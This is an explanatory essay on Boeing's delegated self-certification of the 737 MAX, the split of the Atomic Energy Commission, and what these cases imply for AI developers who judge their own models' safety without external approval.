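# Self-certification at Boeing, the break-up of the Atomic Energy Commission, and what they imply for AI developers who assess their own models

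## Who approves an aircraft or a reactor, and what delegation and promotion mean

Self-certification means that a product's maker or its employees decide whether the product meets safety rules. The best-known American example is Boeing's 737 MAX, an airliner that regulators grounded worldwide for 20 months after two crashes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the government agency responsible for aviation safety, let Boeing employees make many of the official safety findings for the plane.

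An older case, that of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), concerns a regulator's aims. Congress created the AEC in 1946, and from 1954 the law required it both to encourage nuclear power and to keep it safe. In 1974 Congress abolished the AEC and gave its regulatory work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Both cases are relevant to artificial intelligence, where the companies that build the most capable systems also judge whether those systems are safe to release. How relevant they are depends on who applies for an approval, who runs the tests and who signs.

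### Three approvals for an aircraft

A new airliner needs three approvals before an airline can fly it. *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021), a report for the US Congress, describes them as steps from the design to the individual aircraft.

A type certificate covers an aircraft's design. The maker applies for one, and under the U.S. Code the FAA Administrator issues it on finding that the aircraft "is properly designed and manufactured, performs properly" and meets the minimum safety standards. The certificate normally stays valid indefinitely. A maker that changes the design can often apply to amend the existing certificate, and needs a new one only if the FAA finds the change so extensive that the whole design must be investigated again.

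A production certificate covers the factory. To issue one, the FAA must find that the aircraft built there will match the approved design, so it audits the manufacturer's quality system.

The airworthiness certificate covers one aircraft. The registered owner applies for it, and the FAA must find that the aircraft conforms to its type certificate and is in condition for safe operation. In practice, this finding rests largely on the factory approval. According to the FAA's *Production Certificates*, a manufacturer that holds a production certificate can obtain airworthiness certificates for the aircraft it builds "without further showing".

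The type certificate takes the most judgement of the three. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides the process of getting the type and production certificates into seven phases, each with tasks for the maker and the agency. The maker briefs the FAA and applies. The FAA then sets the "certification basis", the list of rules that the design must meet, and writes special conditions for any feature so new that no existing rule covers it. Next, the maker drafts certification plans that state how it will show compliance with each rule, whether by test, analysis, inspection or simulation, and the FAA decides whether those methods are sound. While the maker prepares its factory, the FAA audits it. The tests and the final design review follow, after which the FAA issues the type certificate and then the production certificate.

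Most of the evidence that an aircraft meets federal requirements comes from the company applying for approval. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, which collects the binding rules of federal agencies, the applicant is responsible for all the inspections and tests needed to determine compliance. It provides the test pilot, reports the results and certifies in writing that it has complied. The FAA oversees the official flight tests and may carry out any flight or ground test of its own that it considers necessary.

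Under the rules, the applicant *shows* compliance and the FAA *finds* compliance, which means officially judging that the applicant's evidence is good enough. Delegation concerns the finding, so Boeing would have tested the 737 MAX itself even if the FAA had delegated nothing.

In a process called validation, one country accepts another country's approval of an aircraft after a limited review of its own. The FAA may issue a type certificate for an imported aircraft if the United States has an agreement with the country where the designer is based. That country's authority must certify that it has examined and tested the design and found that it meets the applicable requirements, and the applicant must supply supporting technical data. Validation spares the second authority from repeating the whole investigation, but it also makes that authority rely heavily on the quality of the original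 investigation.

### Licensing a reactor

For a nuclear power plant, the applicant is the company that wants to build and run it. Every American commercial reactor operating when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* appeared in 2020 was licensed in two steps, first with a construction permit and then with an operating licence.

The company first submits a Safety Analysis Report, which contains the reactor's design, data on the site, and an account of hypothetical accidents and the features that would prevent them or limit their effects. NRC staff check this against the regulations, including those on earthquake risk, the surrounding population, the plant's expected response to accidents and the company's competence to operate it. They publish their conclusions in a Safety Evaluation Report. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards,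 a separate panel of experts, also reviews the application and advises the five commissioners who head the NRC. The law requires a public hearing before the agency grants a construction permit. In the 2020 account, this hearing took place before a board of one lawyer and two technical members. The company later files a final version of its safety analysis, and the staff and the committee review the plant again before it can operate.

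Since 1989 companies have been able to apply for a combined licence, which covers both construction and operation. It lists the inspections, tests and analyses that the company must perform and the results it must achieve. The plant may start only after the Commission has verified that the company achieved those results.

Parts of this procedure changed in 2026. In March the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) announced a third licensing route, open to any type of reactor, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*. *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), an NRC rule in force since 15 May, loosened the procedure for the compulsory hearings. Opponents of a licence can also obtain a hearing, and in October the agency set schedules meant to finish most of those contested cases in about a year,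 according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). The October rule did not change the NRC's duty to evaluate safety independently. In November the agency announced that the advisory committee would concentrate on new designs and the issues that matter most for safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

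Reactor licensing, like aircraft certification, relies mainly on material that the applicant supplies. When the NRC certifies a standard reactor design, for example, it bases its safety review primarily on the applicant's information. But no employee of the applicant makes a finding on the NRC's behalf in any of the steps above. The agency's staff evaluate the evidence, and the agency grants the licence.

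### What the FAA delegates

Delegation means that a regulator authorises outside people or firms to make official findings on its behalf. In aviation, the U.S. Code lets the FAA Administrator delegate to a "qualified private person" any matter related to the examination, testing and inspection needed for a certificate, as well as the issuing of the certificate.

Delegation is older than the FAA. Federal aviation agencies relied on private individuals for inspections and tests as far back as the 1920s, and in the 1940s the government began appointing engineers and inspectors who worked for the manufacturers. The FAA says it still delegates because it lacks the resources to keep up with an expanding industry, and because delegating routine tasks frees its own staff for safety-critical and novel ones. This is believable, given that in 2021, by Elias's account, the FAA's certification service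 had about 1,350 staff and oversaw about 1,600 manufacturers. Congress had also generally encouraged the agency to delegate more.

For most of this history the FAA appointed individuals. In 2005 it created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), a programme that lets a company's own staff carry out certification work for the agency. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Organization Designation Authorization* rules distinguish the ODA holder, which is the company, from the ODA unit, an identifiable group of at least two people inside the company who do the FAA's work. These people are called unit members, and at Boeing they are also called authorized representatives. According to the FAA's *Delegated Organizations*, a holder typically performs functions it would otherwise ask the FAA to perform, such as approving changes to its own designs. In March 2021 only 13 manufacturers could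 use an ODA for type certification of their own products. Boeing had delegated authority over all three kinds of approval.

The company pays unit members, but their authority comes from the government, and in the FAA's words they are "legally distinct from and act independent of the organizations that employ them". Legal independence does not guarantee that an engineer will feel independent when a manager is pressing for an answer, so the rules require the company to give unit members enough authority to do the job and to keep them free of conflicting duties and other interference.

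On paper, the FAA keeps broad control. It approves the manual governing the unit's procedures and can inspect the company's facilities and records at any time, for any reason. It can reconsider a delegate's decision on its own initiative and must change or reverse one it judges unreasonable. It can also rescind the delegation whenever it considers that appropriate.

Congress added further limits in December 2020, after the 737 MAX crashes. If the failure of an airliner feature could be hazardous or catastrophic, the FAA must now review the assumptions about human factors, including how pilots will react, before it delegates the finding of compliance. Routine tasks are exempt. Since January 2022, the FAA has also had to approve each new unit member at companies that design aircraft or major components. The law also prohibits supervisors at airliner manufacturers from interfering with a unit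 member's work.

### Four ways to arrange an assessment

"The company checked its own product" can describe quite different situations, depending largely on who chose the assessor and who can overrule or dismiss it.

In some cases the maker tests and judges its own product, which is called self-assessment, and no regulator approves it. For example, the FAA does not certify powered ultralights that weigh less than 254 pounds empty and have a top speed of at most 55 knots. No official has to accept the maker's assessment of the design before the first flight, however carefully or badly the maker did it.

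Under delegation, company employees may do much the same engineering work, but the finding belongs to the regulator, which can reverse it or withdraw the delegated power. Boeing's Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) is an example of delegation.

A maker can also hire an outside assessor. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). An outside auditor may be franker about a product's faults than the people who built it, but the maker usually decides what the auditor sees and whether to hire it again.

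Finally, the state can appoint the assessor. The NRC's advisory committee on reactors exists by statute, and a company applying for a licence cannot choose or replace its members.

Assessment by outsiders is usually called third-party assessment, which means testing or audit by a body that neither built the product nor is controlled by its maker. A state-appointed assessor easily fits this definition, but one hired by the maker fits it only to the extent that the fee and contract leave it free to report what it finds, which has to be checked in each case.

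### Promotion and capture

None of the four arrangements determines the assessor's goals. A promotional mandate is an agency's legal or executive duty to help an industry grow. The AEC had one under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Our History*, the AEC tried through its regulatory programmes to protect the public without "imposing excessive requirements that would inhibit the growth of the industry".

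Regulatory capture is a regulator's drift toward serving the firms it oversees. For example, an agency is on the way to capture if inspectors who hope for jobs at the companies they inspect start to waive tests that would delay a launch, even if the agency's statute covers only safety. A promotional mandate is different because it is public and lawful. AEC officials who weighed the industry's growth against a new safety requirement were doing what Congress had asked of them. Delegation also differs from capture because it is an open policy with a legal basis, although it might make capture more likely, and critics of the FAA argue that it did.

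The Boeing case concerns who does the checking, while the AEC case concerns the goals Congress set for the checker. Either problem can occur without the other, and fixing one may do nothing for the other. Splitting an agency in two would not transfer any findings from a company's engineers to the government's. Returning every finding to the government would not help much if the officials responsible for them also had orders to get the product to market.

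### Where AI developers stand

As of early December 2026, no regulator in the United States approves a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems, before its developer releases it. The auditors mentioned above stem from an accord that the six companies signed with President Trump in September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described the accord as voluntary, and a report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) still called it "nonbinding". At the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House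 was considering whether to give the accord legal force. So when a developer judges its own model safe enough to release, no one has delegated that judgment to it. In that respect, its legal position is closer to the ultralight maker's than to Boeing's.

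## How Boeing and the FAA certified the 737 MAX

### From individual engineers to a company programme

Boeing employees made official findings for the government long before the 737 MAX. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020), which a panel of aviation experts wrote after the crashes, traces the practice at Boeing to the 707 airliner of the 1950s. At that time, the government delegated its work to individuals, called designees. By Elias's account, the FAA began designating whole organisations in the 1980s, and in 1998 an advisory committee recommended the broader programme that became the ODA in 2005. Boeing switched to an ODA in 2009 and used it for the 787, the 737 MAX and the 777X.

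The switch from individual designees to an ODA changed who appointed and oversaw Boeing's engineers, though they could do the same calculations as before. An FAA adviser observes and rates an individual designee's work. In an ODA, the company evaluates and appoints the unit's members under FAA guidelines, and the unit oversees them. An FAA team supervises the unit as a whole, with yearly reviews and a detailed audit every two years.

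The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, recommended that unit members have open lines of communication with FAA engineers "without fear of punitive action or process violation". This suggests that unit members had found it difficult to contact the FAA.

Boeing's unit was also much larger than the FAA office that supervised it. In January 2020 the unit had 1,399 members, 1,004 of them in engineering. The FAA office in Seattle that mainly oversees Boeing's airliners had about 40 employees in 2021, according to Elias. Other FAA staff helped, including test pilots and specialists in pilot training, so the ratio of 35 to 1 overstates the imbalance. But the Seattle office had to make the findings that the FAA had kept for itself as well as supervise Boeing's unit.

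Designees may not approve unproven technologies, special conditions or exemptions from the rules, which are left to the government. The FAA also meant to keep novel and safety-critical work for its own staff, so how new a feature looked at the start of a project influenced who would examine it. In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's ODA for three years.

### A new aircraft on a 1967 certificate

In 2011 Boeing faced a more fuel-efficient competitor, the Airbus A320neo, and believed it had no time to design a new aircraft, so it decided to put larger, more efficient engines on the existing 737. In 2012 it applied to amend the 737's type certificate, which dated from 1967.

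To get an amended certificate, the maker has to show the FAA that the changed parts, and the parts that the changes affect, meet current rules. It need not prove the rest again. It can also ask for exceptions where meeting a current rule would add little safety or would be impractical. The FAA listed 201 "significant changes" between the MAX and its predecessor, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report after an 18-month investigation.

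Since 1982, new airliners have commonly had a central cockpit warning system that displays faults and helps pilots decide which to deal with first. Boeing argued that fitting one to the MAX would cost too much for the safety gained, and the FAA agreed to make an exception. The 737 family remained the only Boeing airliner on sale without such a system. Some experts think one might have reduced the pilots' confusion in the two crashes.

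The U.S. Department of Transportation Special Committee asked a wide range of people in the industry and government whether a completely new certificate would have produced a safer aircraft, and reported that all of them said no. That answer seems too sweeping, because a new certificate would have made the old warning system much harder to keep. The Joint Authorities Technical Review located the weakness in the procedure for changed aircraft. It found that Boeing and the FAA had followed this procedure, but that it dealt with changes one at a time and did not require anyone to analyse how they all interacted.

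### How MCAS worked

The older 737's engines hung only 17 inches above the ground, so the MAX's larger engines would not fit in the same place, and Boeing mounted them further forward and higher. This changed how the aircraft behaved at a high angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle is too great, the wing stalls, which means it loses lift and the aircraft starts to fall. On the MAX, adding thrust when the nose was already high tended to push it higher still.

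The engines also affected how the controls felt. In one required test, the pilot pulls back on the control column during a tightening turn at high speed. The rules call for smooth handling, but on the MAX the column's resistance weakened partway through the turn. Boeing first considered small metal vanes on the wings, but these did not solve the problem, so it chose software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

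Accounts of MCAS's purpose differ in emphasis. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure stressed the danger of a stall, while the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) described MCAS as a way to keep the handling consistent with earlier 737s. Boeing also needed consistent handling because it had set out to spare airlines the cost of extensive retraining.

MCAS worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. A vane on the side of the fuselage measured the angle of attack. If the reading was too high, MCAS turned the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The pilot could reverse this with switches that also moved the stabiliser. Five seconds later MCAS reset, and if the reading was still high, it pushed the nose down again. This cycle continued for as long as the reading stayed high, even if it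 was wrong.

The aircraft had two of these vanes, one on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a single broken vane could set it off. The FAA (2021) listed the reliance on a single sensor first among the system's safety issues and the repeated commands second.

### Why one sensor passed

To decide how reliable a system must be, engineers first ask what would happen if it failed. The U.S. Department of Transportation Special Committee describes the three main parts of Boeing's safety assessment for the MAX. A functional hazard assessment lists the possible failures and sorts them by severity. A failure modes and effects analysis identifies how each component could fail, how the crew would notice and what they would do. A fault tree analysis then calculates the probability of a bad outcome from the probabilities of the failures that could cause it.

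Failures are classed as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and the more severe the failure, the rarer the maker must show it to be. This largely determines how many sensors a system needs. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a vane gives a false high reading once in 100,000 flight hours. A system that relies on one vane will then misfire about that often. If the system acts only when two independent vanes agree, both must fail in the same hour, and the probability falls to 1/100,000 × 1/100,000, or one in 10 billion. One misfire in 100,000 hours might be tolerable if pilots can easily handle it, but would be far too frequent if it destroys the aircraft.

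The case for a single sensor therefore depended on the severity class, which depended in turn on how well pilots were likely to respond. Boeing rated a false activation of MCAS as less serious than a "runaway" stabiliser, which keeps moving without a command. Pilots already had to train for a runaway stabiliser, and the analysis considered whether they were likely to complete the procedure effectively.

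Boeing assumed that pilots would react quickly. It based this assumption on FAA guidance, which said that the pilot "will take immediate action" to relieve heavy forces on the controls. Boeing had made the same assumption for other models.

Boeing also had evidence that pilots might not respond in time. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation of MCAS in a flight simulator and judged the result "catastrophic", because the aircraft had picked up too much speed to recover. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing never gave this result to the FAA, the airlines or their pilots. One test can't establish how often pilots would be this slow, but it shows that a few seconds of human behaviour could determine whether the same failure belonged in the mildest classes or the worst one, and that even a professional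 test pilot could respond too slowly.

A warning light could also affect the severity rating of a failure. Notes from a Boeing meeting in May 2014 list an MCAS failure as "minor" if a cockpit warning alerted the pilots to it and "major" if none did. Boeing had considered a dedicated MCAS light in 2012 but dropped it, later explaining that an existing light for a related system was sufficient.

In 2015 Boeing engineers, including a unit member, questioned MCAS's reliance on a single sensor. In 2016 they asked what would happen if the sensor gave false readings and whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. The committee found that colleagues did not investigate these concerns thoroughly enough and in some cases dismissed them. Nobody passed the concerns on to the FAA, and no rule required anyone to. The project's chief engineer, who approved MCAS, told the committee's staff that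 he had not known that it relied on one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly.

### New to Boeing, an addition for everyone else

The 737 already had a "speed trim" system, which adjusted the stabiliser automatically, and MCAS was technically part of it. In May 2013 a group of Boeing employees discussed how to describe the new function. One of them wrote in the minutes that if they emphasised that it was new, there might be "greater certification and training impact". They decided to use the name MCAS only inside the company and to present it to outsiders as an addition to speed trim. They took the plan to a unit member, who was supposed to represent the FAA, and the unit member agreed.

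Pilot training was expensive. The FAA ranks the training that pilots need for a new version of an aircraft from Level A, which can consist of reading a bulletin, to Level E, which requires a full flight simulator or the aircraft itself. Boeing wanted pilots of the older 737 to need no more than Level B for the MAX, which lectures or a computer course can satisfy. In an email of May 2013, the chief engineer limited the training to 16 hours and listed a side effect of MCAS on the autopilot among the risks to meeting that limit.

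Boeing denies that it hid anything. In September 2020 it told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that its employees had repeatedly told the FAA, foreign regulators and customers about MCAS by name and had described it as new. The committee accepted that Boeing had not concealed the system's existence but criticized how Boeing had explained the system.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review reached a similar view but paid less attention to motives. It found that the FAA "was not completely unaware of MCAS", but that separate groups received the information in fragments. FAA engineers could not have learned from the formal documents what signals the system used or how far it could move the stabiliser. An earlier version of MCAS had flown on a military tanker based on the Boeing 767, but the review considered the MAX version different enough to count as novel. Had the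 FAA known the full details, it would probably have opened an issue paper, its formal procedure for settling a difficult question about a design. According to the review, an issue paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the hinged surface that pilots move with the column.

### The change of March 2016

Boeing first designed MCAS for tightening turns at high speed. Test flights began in January 2016, and that March Boeing extended the system to low speeds, where the nose also tended to rise at high angles of attack. Air presses less hard on the tail at low speed, so the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect. The new version could therefore push the nose down much more strongly. The chairman of the Joint Authorities Technical Review said MCAS had gone from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system".

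The review team found that Boeing had not updated the certification documents to reflect the changes to MCAS, had not adequately reviewed its assumptions, and had not identified how much extra work the new version of MCAS might create for the crew. The Inspector General of the Department of Transportation, who audits the FAA, reached the same conclusion about the documents. According to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020), Boeing failed to submit documents on the modifications, including the large increase in the system's power to lower the nose.

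FAA employees who took part in the flight tests knew about the change, according to the Inspector General's findings as reported by Courthouse News. The certification engineers, and the staff who decided how much training pilots would need, said they did not. Boeing had a duty to document the change, and the FAA had no reliable way of telling those engineers and staff what its own pilots had learned.

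On 30 March 2016, hours after the MAX's senior managers had approved the redesign of MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove all references to the system from the flight crew operations manual, and the agency agreed. Boeing argued that MCAS operated only "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". This was a reasonable description when the sensor worked, because airline pilots rarely fly close to a stall, but it was wrong when the sensor failed, since MCAS could then act during an ordinary climb.

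Boeing's chief executive later defended leaving MCAS out of the manual, saying that a manual should contain what pilots need to fly, without extra detail about systems. The omission also kept information from the FAA. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, the FAA board that set the training requirements did not fully understand MCAS and so could not properly judge what pilots needed to learn. In January 2017 Boeing also asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the tables that list the differences between the MAX and the older 737.

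### How much of the work the FAA delegated

The FAA divided the certification of the MAX into about 90 plans, each covering part of the aircraft, and decided which to delegate to Boeing. A timeline by the U.S. Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG, 2020) shows that the FAA delegated 28 of 87 plans (32%) in 2013. By November 2016, four months before the MAX was certified, the timeline shows Boeing with 79 of 91 (87%). The department's Special Committee, which counted slightly differently, reported that the FAA initially kept 58 of 93 plans and delegated 35, and that it initially kept 67 of the 129 plans for flight tests.

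Both counts show that the FAA kept most of the work at first. The Special Committee called the later shift toward delegation typical of a large project, in which the agency delegates more as it becomes comfortable with the design. This policy is sensible if the design stays the same while the agency learns more about it, but the design of MCAS changed and most of the responsible engineers did not know.

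A percentage of plans also treats every plan as equally important. The plans that mattered for MCAS were those for the flight controls and the stabiliser. The FAA delegated the plan for the flight control computers, which contained the MCAS software, to Boeing in September 2016, six months after Boeing had made MCAS stronger. According to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*, Boeing eventually received the stabiliser plan too.

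The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure gave an even higher figure, writing that designees "in many instances" perform more than 90% of the FAA's certification activities. It cited the Inspector General, who had reported from FAA data that four American aircraft manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft in 2018. That figure combines four companies and covers the year after the FAA certified the MAX. It also counts every approval, however routine, so it does not measure how much of the safety-critical judgement the companies exercised. For the MAX itself, 87% of the plans is the better figure.

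The FAA issued the amended type certificate on 8 March 2017, and the first airline received its aircraft that May. In August Boeing noticed that some MAX aircraft lacked a working cockpit alert for a possible fault in an angle-of-attack vane. Elias reports that Boeing never formally notified the FAA or the airlines, although it mentioned the matter in revised certification documents in October. Neither of the aircraft that crashed had the alert.

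### Two crashes

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta and crashed into the Java Sea about 12 minutes later, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty vane had indicated that the nose was far too high. During the last six or seven minutes, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots kept trying to raise it. When the flight data ended, the stabiliser was almost fully in the nose-down position.

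On 6 November Boeing sent airlines a bulletin, and the next day the FAA issued an emergency directive with a procedure for pilots to follow if the stabiliser kept moving on its own. Neither document mentioned MCAS. Boeing explained the system to airlines on 10 November, after some had asked for more information.

Later that month the FAA estimated that leaving the aircraft as it was would cause 2.68 deaths per million flight hours, about 27 times its limit for airliners of one death per 10 million hours. That meant roughly 15 crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA concluded that Boeing had to redesign the software but that the new pilot procedure would keep the risk acceptable until July 2019. That conclusion again relied on pilots to recognise the problem and respond correctly. In January 2019 the agency began to review how it had certified MCAS. According to the Inspector General,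 this was the first time anyone had given the agency the full details of how the system worked.

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. The vane connected to MCAS had indicated that the nose was pointing up at about 75 degrees, while the other vane showed the few degrees of a normal climb. MCAS had again pushed the nose down repeatedly in response to the false reading.

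The two crashes killed 346 people, and a diver died while recovering bodies from the Java Sea. China and the European Union were among the first to ground the MAX. The FAA followed on 13 March 2019 and kept the aircraft grounded until November 2020, when it approved new software and pilot training. In 2019 it also withdrew Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates for individual MAX aircraft.

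## The view that manufacturers should not certify their own safety-critical work

After the two 737 MAX crashes, many critics concluded that Boeing should never have had so much power over the approval of its own aircraft. The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure made this case at length. Boeing and the FAA had both suggested that the MAX's certification followed the rules. The staff argued that if an aircraft could comply with the rules and still crash twice in five months, the system that approved it was "fundamentally flawed".

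Passengers can die if a safety finding is wrong, and they have no part in making it. Paul Njoroge, who lost his wife, three children and mother-in-law on the Ethiopian flight, told the committee of his nightmares about the children's last moments. The critics wanted the people who judge an aircraft's safety to answer to the public, and they doubted that Boeing's employees could.

### How the conflict of interest works

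The argument holds even if everyone is honest. Boeing pays, supervises and promotes its unit members, who work alongside other Boeing employees. Boeing also sets the deadlines. Senior managers of the MAX kept a countdown clock in their conference room, and after the first flight in 2016 the company gave the chief project engineer stock options as thanks for keeping to the schedule. A unit member who withholds an approval delays their own colleagues and managers, and the FAA can't give them a raise for doing so.

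In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the 737 MAX, three unions representing agency staff objected to a reorganisation that they said would cut engineers' involvement in overseeing certification by 60% and make the agency rely more on later audits. They wrote that assuming a company with a large financial stake would always make the right findings "contradicts human nature". The unions had jobs to protect, but they gave this warning before either MAX crash.

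Delegation can also make it hard to separate showing compliance from finding it. Boeing described this problem in slides for its unit members from around the end of 2016, which the U.S. House of Representatives (2020) printed with a hearing record. Boeing often asked its most senior engineers to devise cheaper ways of showing compliance. Some were also unit members, so the same engineer could develop a proposal for Boeing and then approve it for the government.

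The FAA also depended on Boeing for information. Under the ODA, Boeing managers and advisers acted as intermediaries between unit members and the FAA's engineers, partly to limit the number of questions the agency received. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that unit members could contact the FAA's Boeing office only on technical matters, to understand an accepted method of showing compliance. They had to take broader concerns to someone at Boeing.

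Before the MAX, FAA investigations found that some Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the agency had represented the company instead. In a December 2015 settlement, Boeing paid $12 million and agreed that the top two officials in its ODA would not advocate for the company.

### What Boeing's engineers reported

In November 2016 Boeing surveyed its unit members about "undue pressure", which its slides define as unjustified force, coercion or bullying. This includes giving people too little time, threatening their pay, and looking for a unit member who will agree with management. A whistleblower later gave the results to the House committee.

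By 28 November, 523 people had answered, and 39% of them agreed with the statement "I encounter situations where I perceive potential undue pressure". Most of that group said it had happened a few times, and 15% said several times or frequently. 29% of respondents agreed with the statement "I am concerned about consequences if I report potential undue pressure".

Other answers were more reassuring. About 90% said they were comfortable raising such pressure with their own managers, and 82% were confident the company's process would deal with it. The FAA interviewed about 50 unit members between August 2016 and January 2017 and, according to Boeing's slides, found no unaddressed cases of undue pressure. But employees who are afraid to report a problem may also keep quiet about it in an interview.

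The wording behind the 39% figure, "perceive potential", sets a low bar. The survey also covered staff on a range of airliners, as Bloomberg noted, so it does not measure pressure on the MAX in particular. Judging by the unit's later size, only about a third of its members replied. People with a grievance may have been more likely than others to reply, or less likely if they were afraid to.

More importantly, a survey of perceived pressure can't show that any finding was wrong, because an engineer who feels pressured can still decide correctly. A better test would be to recheck a sample of findings made by unit members and a sample made by FAA engineers, then compare the error rates. The 29% is the more worrying number, because delegation relies on unit members to speak up when something is wrong.

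Later surveys suggest some improvement. According to Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing's Delegated Workforce*, the share of respondents reporting interference fell from 40.1% in 2019 to 13.9% in May 2022, and the share worried about retaliation fell from 37.1% to 24.1%. Boeing ran the first survey itself and hired an outside firm for the second, which used questions developed with the FAA, so the two are not strictly comparable. But in the FAA's own survey in mid-2021, 35% of the Boeing employees interviewed raised conflicts of interest or a lack of independence, according to Aviacionaldia (2021). That year Boeing agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle allegations of undue pressure on unit members at its 787 factory in South Carolina.

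The Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021), written by the committee's Democratic staff, draws on accounts from seven named engineers and managers from Boeing, the FAA and the engine maker GE. Richard Kucera, formerly of GE, said he had to prepare engines for tests of whether they matched their approved design and also conduct those tests for the FAA. He said this "would cross a line that should not be crossed". The accounts of seven people who chose to come forward can't show how common such conflicts are, but Kucera's suggests that they were not limited to Boeing.

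### When FAA managers overruled their specialists

The critics also accused the FAA's managers of siding with Boeing against the agency's own engineers, most notably in three cases, two of which involved the 787.

One concerned the 787's lithium batteries. According to Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer, a colleague had warned managers that a battery fire could be catastrophic without a fireproof enclosure. The FAA certified the aircraft in 2011 without requiring an enclosure. In January 2013, batteries on two 787s caught fire or emitted smoke, and the FAA grounded the fleet. It then required changes including a steel box around the battery, vented to the outside, as the colleague had proposed.

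In February 2019 the FAA's Boeing office rejected Boeing's assessment of how well the 787's fuel tanks were protected from lightning. Boeing had to add up the chances of ignition from every feature without a backup, but it had left some features out. In its letter, the office called Boeing's reading of the requirement "incorrect" but allowed Boeing's own unit to approve the corrected document without sending it back to the FAA. According to the House committee, FAA managers overruled their specialists on the 787's lightning protection and sided with Boeing.

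The dispute over the MAX was about the cable that controls the rudder. If an engine broke apart during take-off, fragments could cut the cable just when the pilots needed the rudder to keep the aircraft straight. FAA managers accepted Boeing's argument that it had reduced this danger as far as was practical. Someone challenged the decision through an internal safety programme, and in November 2016 the FAA convened a panel of its specialists. They judged that at least two design changes still looked practical, including splitting the cable into two separate paths through the danger zone, and that Boeing's evidence to the contrary was insufficient.

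The FAA considered a redesign impractical so late in the project, and it required Boeing to show that any increase in risk over the previous 737 was negligible. It had also made a similar decision on the Airbus A320neo, the MAX's main competitor, so the rudder case looks more like leniency toward manufacturers in general than favouritism toward Boeing.

The battery case is the most persuasive of the three because later events supported the engineer. But critics tend to remember the warnings that came true, and three disputes can't show how often managers were right to overrule a specialist.

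MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, surveyed the FAA's safety staff between October 2019 and February 2020, and the results suggest that the problem went beyond these disputes. In the certification service, 56% of respondents said that outside pressure got in the way of safety decisions. One employee compared meetings with Boeing to "a knife fight with Nerf weapons" (toy guns that fire foam darts). Only a quarter of the 7,147 people invited replied, so the results may not represent the whole staff.

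This evidence complicates the case against self-certification. In these disputes the FAA's own managers had the final say, so a ban on delegation would not have changed who decided. The House staff described the FAA's weakness toward Boeing as regulatory capture. If they were right, returning every finding to the agency would move the work to people also under pressure from Boeing.

### The expert panel of 2024

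Congress's December 2020 reform law ordered a panel of aviation and government experts to examine how companies used their delegated powers. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, conducted about 250 interviews and met employees at six sites. Its report, which the FAA published in February 2024, focused on safety culture, safety management and the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). It is therefore better evidence on whether ODA unit members felt free to speak than on whether their findings were correct.

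Five years after the crashes, the panel's outside review still found the mechanism that the critics had described. The panel found a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and its workers (Koenig, 2024), and employees who checked the company's aircraft doubted that they could raise problems without retaliation. Boeing had by then grouped many unit members under supervisors with regulatory experience. The panel considered this an improvement but found that managers could still retaliate through pay and furlough rankings (Patient Safety Learning, *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, 2024). Managers who set pay and promotions also typically investigated safety reports, sometimes within their own chain of command (Skift, *Boeing's Safety Culture Falls Short, FAA Expert Panel Says*).

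The panel made 53 recommendations, 44 of them to Boeing, seven to the FAA and two to both. It gave Boeing six months to produce a plan, but the head of the FAA cut that to 90 days, as the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee noted at a hearing in April 2024. The FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) states that the agency accepted all 53 recommendations that September and was tracking the completion of each.

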